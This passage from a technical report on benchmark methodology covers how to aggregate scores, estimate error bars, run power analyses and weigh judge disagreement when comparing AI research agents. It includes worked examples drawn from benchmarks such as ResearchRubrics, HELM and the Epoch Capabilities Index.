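Designers can ignore the size of the gaps between scores and use only the order of the systems on each task. A system's win rate on a task is the share of the other systems that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over tasks. HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks that began in 2022, used this method in its early versions, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes. If there are no ties, the method ranks systems in the same order as a Borda count with tasks as the voters. A Borda count is an election rule that gives each candidate points based on their position in each voter's ranking.

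When results are combined by rank, no task can dominate through its scale, because winning by 1 point counts the same as winning by 50. But ranks don't show how large an improvement is, so *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of innovation by AI agents, converts them into absolute scores.

Adding a system can still reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and loses to it on two. A's mean win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Now add C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins, and comes between B and A on the other two:

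| Order on the task | Number of tasks | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean | 5 | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now leads, although A still beats it on three of the five tasks. HELM switched to average scores in 2025.

Ranking models by mean win rate makes a benchmark harder to game than ranking them by average score. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to add to a model's training data to rank it first. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under a plain average. A model trained on a few tasks could raise its average by scoring far above the others on them, but its win rate on each task can't exceed 100%. The tasks had short answers, but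 the same arithmetic applies to scores for research reports.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, concludes that no single way of combining scores can satisfy all preferences. When grading research answers, fixed references or plain rubric percentages are usually easier to defend than ranks, because adding a new system doesn't change what earlier scores mean. Designers can also calculate win rates as a check.

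### Merging measures of one answer

A research report can have excellent content and poor citations, or the reverse. LifeSearch uses one rubric for everything, with criteria for seven qualities, including accuracy, citations, reasoning and presentation. The weight of citations in a task therefore depends on how many criteria mention them and how much weight the annotators gave each one. Citations can count for much more in one task than in another, even if nobody intended that.

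Reporting separate scores with fixed weights, such as the 80%, 10% and 10% in ICBCBench, shows readers how the total is calculated. But a measure's effect on the ranking also depends on how much systems differ on it. Suppose presentation has a weight of 30% and all systems score between 85 and 90 on it, while citation accuracy has a weight of 10% and scores range from 20 to 80. Presentation can change the total by at most 1.5 points, and citation accuracy by up to 6. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for scientific discovery, rescales each measure between its own floor and ceiling before combining them. This helps if the units differ, but a measure on which all systems do equally well will still have little influence on the ranking.

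A weighted average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A report that scores 90% for content and 10% for citations gets the same unweighted average as one that scores 50% for both. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the first report 30% and the second 50%. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on automated research, uses a geometric mean to combine a method's results in different settings of the same task, because it penalises uneven performance. The drawback is that a single zero makes the whole score zero.

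Some failures deserve a zero for the whole attempt. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes several such rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one coding benchmark, an attempt scores zero if it fails any requirement that would stop a project from accepting the code. GDP.pdf, a set of 100 questions about long professional documents, is stricter. Its main score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion, and it reports the average share of criteria met as a secondary result.

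GDP.pdf's main score, the share of tasks on which a system meets every criterion, can be much lower than its secondary score, the share of criteria met. Each task has about 13 criteria. If a system had a 95% chance of meeting each of 13 independent criteria, it would meet all of them 51% of the time. At 90% per criterion, it would do so only 25% of the time, so a 5-point gap on the secondary score becomes a 26-point gap on the main score. Requiring every criterion suits work that one error would ruin, but an open-ended research report that misses a minor point is usually still useful.

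Artificial Analysis also merges measures of different kinds in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects. Judges check each submission against pass/fail criteria, then compare pairs of submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation. The company converts the pass/fail results into artificial head-to-head matches and fits one set of ratings to all the matches, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model. The ratings show which system's work tends to win, but not whether it wins on substance or on formatting. DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.) avoids this problem by reporting a report's quality and the accuracy of its citations separately.

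### Average, best and worst attempts

Suppose System A writes three experiment plans for the same task and scores 80, 75 and 40, while System B scores 64, 62 and 60. A has the higher average (65 to 62) and the higher best score (80 to 64), but B has the higher worst score (60 to 40).

The average score across attempts is the right figure for someone who will ask once and use the answer they get. The best score from several attempts is useful if people can identify the best attempt, for example by running each program and keeping the fastest. For a literature report, they would need to read all the attempts or trust a judge to choose, and the best score reflects what they would get only if that choice is always right.

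Grading errors also inflate the best score. If five attempts are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 5.8 points too high, and the lowest about 5.8 points too low. Both effects grow with the number of attempts, so a best of ten is not comparable with a best of three.

Worst scores matter most where a single bad answer can do harm. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had models answer 60 medical cases ten times each. To calculate Worst@k, the researchers drew k of the ten scores for each case at random, kept the lowest and averaged these over the cases. If nine answers to a case score 80 and one scores 20, the expected result is 74 for one draw, 68 for two, 50 for five and 20 for all ten. The fall in Worst@k as k rises shows how quickly the risk of a bad answer grows with repeated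 use.

HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, applies the same idea to 5,000 health conversations, grading replies to users rather than research reports. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. For a system averaging 60%, that would mean a worst case of 40%.

The lowest score is a noisy measure because it depends heavily on one attempt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports the average of the worst fifth of runs. For the medical case above, that would be the average of 80 and 20, or 50, which is less extreme than the minimum but still shows that something went badly wrong.

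Tasks with a right answer allow similar measures. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), on reasoning about medical records, reports average accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right at least once, and the share it gets right every time. It also reports how often all attempts agree, right or wrong, because a system that gets few cases right every time could be inconsistent or could be repeating the same mistakes. Designers of research benchmarks could use the same measures by setting a pass mark, although the results would depend on where they set it.

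### Comparing methods task by task

Many papers propose a research method, such as a new way for an agent to search and take notes, and compare it with an older one on a handful of tasks. The average at the bottom of the table often gets the most attention. In this invented table, it favours Method B by a point:

| Task | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 61 | +1 |
| 2 | 55 | 52 | +3 |
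| 3 | 71 | 69 | +2 |
| 4 | 48 | 46 | +2 |
| 5 | 66 | 64 | +2 |
| 6 | 40 | 56 | −16 |
| Average | 57 | 58 | −1 |

Method A does better on five of the six tasks, and the median difference is 2 points in its favour. Its lower average comes entirely from Task 6, so readers need to know what happened on that task. If the agent crashed because of a software fault, fixing the fault might put A ahead on average. If Task 6 was the only task with hundreds of sources, A may be a poor choice for large literature reviews even though it is slightly better elsewhere.

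The column of differences also removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. Method A's scores range from 40 to 71, mostly because some tasks are harder than others, but its advantage over B on the first five tasks ranges only from 1 to 3 points.

It is useful to report a count of wins alongside the average. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* uses Cliff's delta, which is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of comparisons. Here it is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67 in favour of A. *JANUS* compares research methods on 30 tasks. Along with each method's average, it reports the share of tasks on which the method beats at least one existing method, the share on which it beats their median, and the share on which it beats all of them. A method that owes its high average to a few exceptional results would do poorly on the last two.

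Two methods can have the same average score because they perform alike, or because each is much better on half of the tasks. If one method scores 20 points higher on three tasks and 20 points lower on three others, using the better method for each task would raise the average by 10 points over either method alone. Choosing the better method after seeing the scores would exaggerate that gain, because some of the differences are due to luck. Researchers should first find a feature of the tasks, such as the number of sources, that predicts which method does better, and then test that prediction on new tasks.

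Missing results can distort comparisons between systems. In *OR-License* (2026), agents solve planning problems for businesses, and some of their solutions break the rules of the problem. *OR-License* includes a quality measure that covers only valid solutions, but treats it as a diagnostic because the set of valid solutions differs between systems. An agent that solves only the ten easiest problems could have a higher average than one that solves every problem. JANUS scores invalid submissions as zero and keeps all 30 tasks in the calculation.

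Averages hide similar differences between whole systems. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in every domain of LifeSearch, but its average score over three runs was below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Among lower-ranked systems, Hy4 Preview led GLM-5.3 by only half a point overall, but it was 2.4 points ahead on academic and professional literature and 4.8 points behind on everyday facts. The everyday facts domain has only nine tasks, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

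*Position* (2026), a paper about how long evaluation results stay valid, ranked models by their weakest task and compared this with the usual ranking by average score. Among 54 models on ten HELM tasks, most of which had short answers, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but none of the top five by average were in the top five by weakest task. As with model judges, two rankings can correlate highly over a long list of systems and still disagree about the leaders.

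### Composite indices

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They determine the model's expected score on the benchmark:

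expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on the first benchmark and from 25% to 72% on the second.

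Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. It then fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and reports a 90% interval for every other model. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of some of the opponents. It can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, whereas a plain average would favor a model that wasn't tested on the hard ones.

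Fitting a single capability for each model relies on the strong assumption that a model ahead of another on one benchmark should be ahead on all of them, apart from noise. If a model is unusually good at literature reviews and ordinary at everything else, the fit treats most of that strength as noise. New results can also change the estimated difficulties and slopes, which can shift the positions of older models that were close together.

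Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how the index prepares scores from its 59 benchmarks. The index rescales scores so that random guessing gets zero. On a test with four choices per question, 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. If a benchmark has known errors, the index sets the highest achievable score to one. When a model has results at several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort, the index takes the best. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but a model tested at more settings has more chances of a lucky score.

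Very little of the ECI comes from graded research answers. One of its benchmarks, DeepResearchBench, is different from the report-writing benchmark by Du and colleagues. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* explains that its scores come from checking answers, for example by measuring how many of the correct items a model found. Another benchmark, LMCA, uses experts' ratings of 1,461 philosophical and similar arguments. Epoch AI describes the score as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', so it measures how well a model judges arguments rather than how well it writes them.

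The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now in version 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, and Artificial Analysis converts its ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to an index out of 100. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change it.

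The science quarter of the index contains no free-form research. It consists of computing tasks that pass only if the results satisfy a set of tests, and physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or code. The closest things to graded reports are AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which together count for 20%. In both, models do professional work from supplied documents and can't search for sources online. A model could become much better at planning experiments or reviewing literature with hardly any change in its index score.

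*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score. LMCA, which tests how well models judge other people's arguments, counts for 60%. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory count for 20% each. Because experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, while the other two parts have ceilings near 100. The highest realistic total is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91. In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, or about 81% of that ceiling. The best models already answer about 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, so that part now does little to distinguish them despite its 20% weight. The index does not yet measure how well models write their own arguments, but the researchers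 have a method for grading these and hope to add such a measure.

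## Error from the choice of tasks and from repeated runs

A benchmark score would differ if the designers had chosen other tasks of the same kind, or if the system had answered the same tasks again. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard formulas for the size of these chance differences, and researchers have since measured the differences on real benchmarks. Most of those measurements come from mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check, so they are only a rough guide to how much scores for research answers vary.

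### The error in a score and in a gap

The standard error of an average over n independent tasks is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by √n. This follows from how variances add. If each task score has variance v, the total has variance n × v. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves v / n. The standard error is the square root of v / n.

The variance of pass/fail scores is p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula even for fractional scores, which makes the error bars too wide. If a system's reports average 65% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula would give a standard deviation of 48 points.

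When two systems answer different tasks, the variances of their averages add, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of (A's standard error² + B's standard error²). When they answer the same tasks, it is better to subtract the scores task by task and use the spread of the differences:

standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the per-task differences / √n

In the invented six-task comparison of Methods A and B, A leads by an average of 2 points over the first five tasks. The unpaired formula gives that lead a standard error of 5.8 points because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. The paired formula gives 0.3 because A's lead on each task is between 1 and 3 points. Adding Task 6, which B won by 16 points, raises the paired standard error to 3.0. Pairing helps to the extent that both methods score low on the same tasks, and their scores on Task 6 were far apart.

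If the two systems' scores have the same variance and a correlation of r across tasks, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and cuts the standard error by 29%. Systems with opposite strengths can have a negative correlation. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the right one to use. Calculating it requires the scores on each task, so readers can't do it from a leaderboard that shows only averages. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the paired standard error and the correlation for the systems they compare.

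### More tasks or more attempts

A task score varies for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and a system does better on some attempts than on others. If a system makes K attempts at each of n tasks:

variance of the benchmark score = (variance between tasks + variance between attempts / K) / n

Extra attempts at each task reduce only the error from repeated runs, while extra tasks also reduce the error from the choice of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same split to calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), here the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. A high ICC means the system performs consistently on each task, not that the benchmark is good at telling systems apart.

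*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific prediction tasks, provides a recent measurement. An agent called Astra Max made five attempts at each of 29 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The standard deviation between attempts at the same task was 0.150, and that between the task averages was 0.219. Some of the second figure is noise left over from the attempts, and removing it gives about 0.21 for the tasks themselves. These figures imply the following standard errors for the agent's average:

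| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 tasks, one attempt each | 29 | 0.048 |
| 29 tasks, five attempts each | 145 | 0.041 |
| 29 tasks, unlimited attempts | – | 0.039 |
| 145 tasks, one attempt each | 145 | 0.021 |

For the same number of answers, adding new tasks reduces the error much more than repeating existing ones. Four tasks accounted for 71% of the squared variation between attempts, so a team that can't write more tasks should use its extra attempts on the tasks whose scores vary most.

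How much scores vary between attempts depends on the work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got the same score every time on 48 of them. Another run would typically change its 87% success rate by about 1 point. A different set of 50 tasks could easily change it by 5, so error bars based only on repeated runs would make the score look far more precise than it is. Attempts varied more in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 problems in operations research, such as planning and scheduling. The model solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 every time. These counts imply that variation between attempts alone gives a single run's score a standard error of about 3 points and accounts for roughly half of its total variance.

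Variation between attempts matters more when two systems are compared on the same tasks. Subtracting their scores task by task removes the difficulty they share, but the luck in their separate attempts adds up. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with checkable answers and found that, after pairing, attempts usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with one attempt each need a gap of about 11 points for significance at the 5% level if the analysis ignores pairing. Either pairing or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

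It isn't known whether the same balance holds for research reports. Part of the variation between attempts at a report comes from the grader. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had a model judge regrade 100 reports by ten research agents, with slightly shorter wording for the negative criteria. The scores had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points per report, or 0.42 for an average over 98 tasks. Those figures don't include the variation from having the agents write new reports, which could be much larger.

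A common way to measure run-to-run noise is to repeat the whole benchmark a few times and take the standard deviation of the scores, but with three or five runs that estimate is itself very noisy. A better estimate comes from calculating the variance between attempts on each task, averaging it over the tasks, and dividing the average by the number of tasks. In a simulation by Sida Wang with 100 pass/fail questions and five runs, the variance of the usual estimate was about 500 times larger than that of the per-task estimate, so its typical error was about 22 times larger.

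Lowering a model's temperature makes its attempts more alike, but this doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of success on each question becomes either 0 or 100%. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more attempts can't reduce it.

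Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can ignore the variance between tasks. For example, a laboratory that wants to know whether an agent can reproduce 20 particular papers needs only enough attempts at those papers. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), on engineering design, distinguishes performance on its own 26 tasks from performance on similar tasks. With its tasks held fixed, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score over three runs was 0.305 to 0.326. The interval for similar tasks would be wider.

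### Tasks that share a source

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. If five tasks come from the same paper, a system that misunderstands the paper may fail all five, so they provide less information than five tasks from different papers. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. For n tasks in groups of m, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

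design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation between tasks in the same group

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, five from each of 20 papers, and scores on tasks from the same paper have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the benchmark is as precise as one with about 45 independent tasks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when problems share a source, using grade-school mathematics problems with many variants per template. When 100 problems each came from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the usual error bars were no wider. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which is likely far higher than in most research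 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the correlation within a software project was typically only 0.034, but drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Analysts can correct for clusters by adding up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them. Suppose two tasks from one paper score 10 points above the average and two from another score 10 below. Squaring each deviation separately and adding the squares gives 400, so the standard error is √400 / 4, or 5 points. Adding the deviations within each paper first gives 20² + (−20)², or 800, and a standard error of 7.1 points, the same as for two observations. When Miller applied this correction to real results, it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by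 only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

The correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two projects and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one project, they never contained it, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Estimating the correlation from other systems' earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage to about 95%.

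Tasks on the same topic need the correction only if the mix of topics could have been different. FrontierScience has 20 questions each in physics, chemistry and biology, and a new version built to the same plan would have the same mix. Differences between subjects would therefore add nothing to the error, although several questions about the same molecule still might. On a set of mathematics problems, Qiu found that the design-effect formula fitted well when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but that fixing the mix removed the extra error.

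Rubric criteria are also clustered by task. ResearchRubrics has 2,593 criteria, but all the verdicts on a task concern the same report, so its sample size is 101 tasks. Treating each criterion as an independent observation would make the error bars much too narrow.

### The 1.3-point gap

Sharma and colleagues report that Gemini Deep Research leads OpenAI Deep Research by 1.3 points on ResearchRubrics, but they give no error bars, so we have to assume a standard deviation for the per-task differences. If it is 15 points, the standard error of the gap over 101 tasks is 15 / √101, or about 1.5 points. The gap is then only 0.87 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to +4.2 points. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 38% of the time.

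A bigger benchmark could settle the matter. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the true gap is a given size, the test will find a significant difference 80% of the time. A measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. Measured gaps vary around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors. The true gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors, which gives:

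number of tasks = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / true gap)²

Detecting a true gap of 1.3 points with 80% power, given a standard deviation of 15, takes about 1,045 tasks, more than ten times the 101 in ResearchRubrics. With 101 tasks, the chance of detecting that gap is about 14%, and the gap would have to be 4.2 points to give 80% power.

Results from ResearcherBench suggest that a standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Google's and OpenAI's research agents on its 65 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Google led by 7.2 points, or 0.39 standard deviations (p = 0.003), which implies a standard deviation of about 18.5 points. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, Google's lead was 3.9 points and not significant (p = 0.219), which implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. ResearcherBench's questions and rubrics differ from those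 of ResearchRubrics, but the research tasks are similar.

| Standard deviation of differences | Standard error on 101 tasks | Gap in standard errors | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0 | 1.31 | 460 |
| 15 points | 1.5 | 0.87 | 1,045 |
| 18.5 points | 1.8 | 0.71 | 1,590 |
| 25 points | 2.5 | 0.52 | 2,900 |

The gap is not significant under any of these assumptions. The table also leaves out a judge's tendency to favour one system. The formula in *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that adding more tasks can't reduce this error.

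Averaging repeated attempts at each task would somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed. If half of the variance in the differences came from attempts, five reports per task would lower the number from 1,045 to about 630, and unlimited reports would lower it to about 520. Producing more reports takes little work compared with writing more tasks, since each ResearchRubrics task took about 28 hours of human work. At that rate, writing 1,045 tasks would take about 29,000 hours.

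Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap on a typical test takes about 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the differences. Its assumptions of evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions. Most research benchmarks have far fewer questions than that, so they can detect only larger gaps.

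### What a pass mark costs

On FrontierScience's 60 research questions, the best systems originally reached the seven-point pass mark 25% of the time. With one attempt per question, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 60), or 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 36%.

Wang and colleagues averaged 30 attempts per question, so the 11-point margin is an upper limit for their result. The margin would be that large only if the systems always passed some questions and always failed the rest. Sida Wang found that on tests with checkable answers, success rates on individual questions tend to follow a distribution in which half the variance comes from the questions and half from the attempts. If that were true of FrontierScience, averaging 30 attempts would shrink the margin to about 8 points.

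Average rubric points would probably give a more precise comparison than pass rates. Suppose a system's answers average 5.65 points out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a bell-shaped distribution. About 25% of them would reach 7 points. The average on 60 questions would have a margin of error of about half a point, or 5% of the scale, which looks less than half as wide as the pass rate's margin of 11 percentage points.

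That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the same improvement also looks smaller on the points scale. If a better system's answers average half a point more, the gap is 5% of the scale in rubric points, but the pass rate rises by 8.5 percentage points, to 33.5%. Without pairing, the gap is 1.37 standard errors in rubric points and 1.03 in pass rates. Grading with a pass mark therefore requires about 1.8 times as many questions to distinguish the systems equally well. The extra questions may be justified if an incomplete solution has no value, but otherwise a pass mark wastes questions that took experts a long time to write.

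### Intervals for small benchmarks

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell-shaped curve, however the individual scores are distributed. With few tasks, the curve may be lopsided, and the standard deviation in the formula is a rough estimate.

The formula fails most obviously when a system passes or fails every task. If it passes all 20, the scores have no spread, so the formula gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

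Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws a new set of tasks from the original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. The method is easy to adapt. *PhysDesignBench*, for example, draws tasks and then attempts within each task. The bootstrap also works for medians and other scores without a simple formula for the error. But it can only reuse existing scores, so a system that passed all 20 tasks passes them all in every redraw. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the bootstrap was about as unreliable as the normal approximation on small benchmarks.

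For a single pass rate, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, given the standard error at that rate. For 15 passes out of 60, it runs from 16% to 37%, while the normal interval runs from 14% to 36%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the true pass rate before the test, and update it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, 20 passes out of 20 give a 95% Bayesian interval of about 84% to 99.9%. These methods can also estimate the probability that one system is better than another. If A passes 15 of 60 tasks and B passes 20 of a different 60, the probability that B has the higher true rate is about 84%. Many readers will find this more useful than a verdict of "not significant".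 The choice of prior affects the results, but less so as the number of tasks grows. Bowyer and colleagues recommend versions that account for systems answering the same questions or for questions that come in clusters.

Their evidence mostly concerns pass/fail results. Continuous rubric scores usually cause less trouble because they are rarely all identical. A standard adjustment for small samples replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.57 for six tasks, 2.09 for 20 and 1.98 for 101. With this adjustment, the gap in the six-task comparison above is −1 ± 7.7 points. On a benchmark the size of ResearchRubrics, the choice of interval matters much less than the standard deviation.

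### Ranking many systems

A leaderboard with ten systems has 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally good, each pair would still have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, so there would be two or three false findings on average. The chance of at least one would be about 63%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, a gap has to exceed about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. On 101 tasks, if the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, this raises the gap needed for significance from 2.9 points to 4.9. A researcher who decides before the test to compare one new method with one older method doesn't need the correction, but one who picks the largest gap from the table to test does, because choosing that gap involved all the others.

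Luck also tends to raise the top system's score. Under the same assumptions, the highest of ten equally good systems would score about 1.6 points above their average, which is more than the gap at the top of ResearchRubrics. Retesting the leader on new tasks would remove this advantage.

Dividing a small benchmark by task type produces more comparisons, each based on fewer tasks. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares three agents on five types of task, with 8 to 18 tasks of each type, for a total of 15 pairwise comparisons. On one type with eight tasks, OpenAI's o3 beat Claude on reasoning by 1.27 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention. A simple unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is significant for a single comparison but not after correcting for 15, which lowers the threshold to 0.003. Claude's loss to both rivals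 on a type with 18 tasks remains significant after the correction.

For one task type, which has 13 tasks, the paper concludes that no agent is meaningfully better because no difference between agents exceeds 0.45 standard deviations. But each estimated difference has a margin of almost 0.8 standard deviations either way, so the results can't rule out a large difference. Failing to detect a difference is evidence that two systems are similar only if the interval around the estimate excludes every difference large enough to matter.

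In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) bootstrapped rankings of ten models on general chat benchmarks over both prompts and grading runs. With the main judge, four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in a ranking were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the sample of prompts was limited. Those benchmarks had 160 to 805 items, more than most research benchmarks, although the models were not all close in ability. A leaderboard could show this uncertainty by reranking the systems in every bootstrap redraw and publishing each one's range of places, such as second to fifth, instead of a single position.

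## Error from the choice of judge

Grading the same research reports with a different model judge can change whether one system's lead over another is statistically significant. When Rao and Callison-Burch regraded ResearcherBench, Google led OpenAI by a significant 7.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003), but by only 3.9 points with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not significant (p = 0.219).

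### One set of reports, two judges

The two p-values are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look. The leads differ by only 3.3 points, and their 95% intervals (2.7 to 11.7 and −2.5 to 9.7) overlap widely, so the judges may not really disagree about this pair. The third system that the researchers graded, xAI's Grok 3 DeepSearch, shows the problem more clearly:

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
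|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 69.2% | 81.0% | +11.8 |
| OpenAI | 62.0% | 77.1% | +15.1 |
| xAI | 57.9% | 61.8% | +3.9 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave every system a higher score than the other judge did, but the increase for OpenAI's system was almost four times as large as for xAI's. As a result, OpenAI led xAI by 15.3 points with Gemini 3 Flash and by 4.1 with the other judge. No expert checked the verdicts, so it is unknown which judge was more accurate.

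Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each system on 931 yes/no criteria and agreed 78.5% of the time. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash accepted what Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected. Apart from a small group of criteria about quantities, they disagreed most often on criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations. They ranked the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

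Changing the judge doesn't always matter this much. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks that include images, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 grade the same 120 reports by six systems. All three judges put the same system first, but they agreed less on the middle ranks. The Spearman correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.714 to 0.943. With six systems, 0.943 means that two neighbouring systems swapped places.

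### Splitting up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, separates the sources of error in a score and calculates how much each would shrink with more data. When two systems answer the same tasks and have the same judges, the difficulty of the tasks and the strictness of the judges cancel out of the gap between them. Four sources remain:

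- System-by-task: one system is unusually good at a particular task.
- System-by-judge: one judge is unusually kind to a particular system.
- Three-way: one judge is unusually kind to a system on a particular task.
- Rerun noise: the judge gives the same answer a different score the next time.

ResearcherBench shows the difference between strictness and a system-by-judge interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores averaged 5.1 points below the midpoint between the two judges. If it had been equally strict with every system, it would have given OpenAI's system 64.4%, Google's 70.0% and xAI's 54.7%. Its actual scores differed from these by −2.4, −0.8 and +3.2 points. These differences are the interaction, mixed with some noise from the particular questions.

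If each source is expressed as a variance, the error in one system's average score, relative to other systems, is:

error variance = system-by-task / tasks + system-by-judge / judges + three-way / (tasks × judges) + rerun noise / (tasks × judges × runs)

The number of tasks appears in every term except system-by-judge, so only more judges can reduce that one.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest measured gap between two systems that would be significant at the 5% level:

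minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

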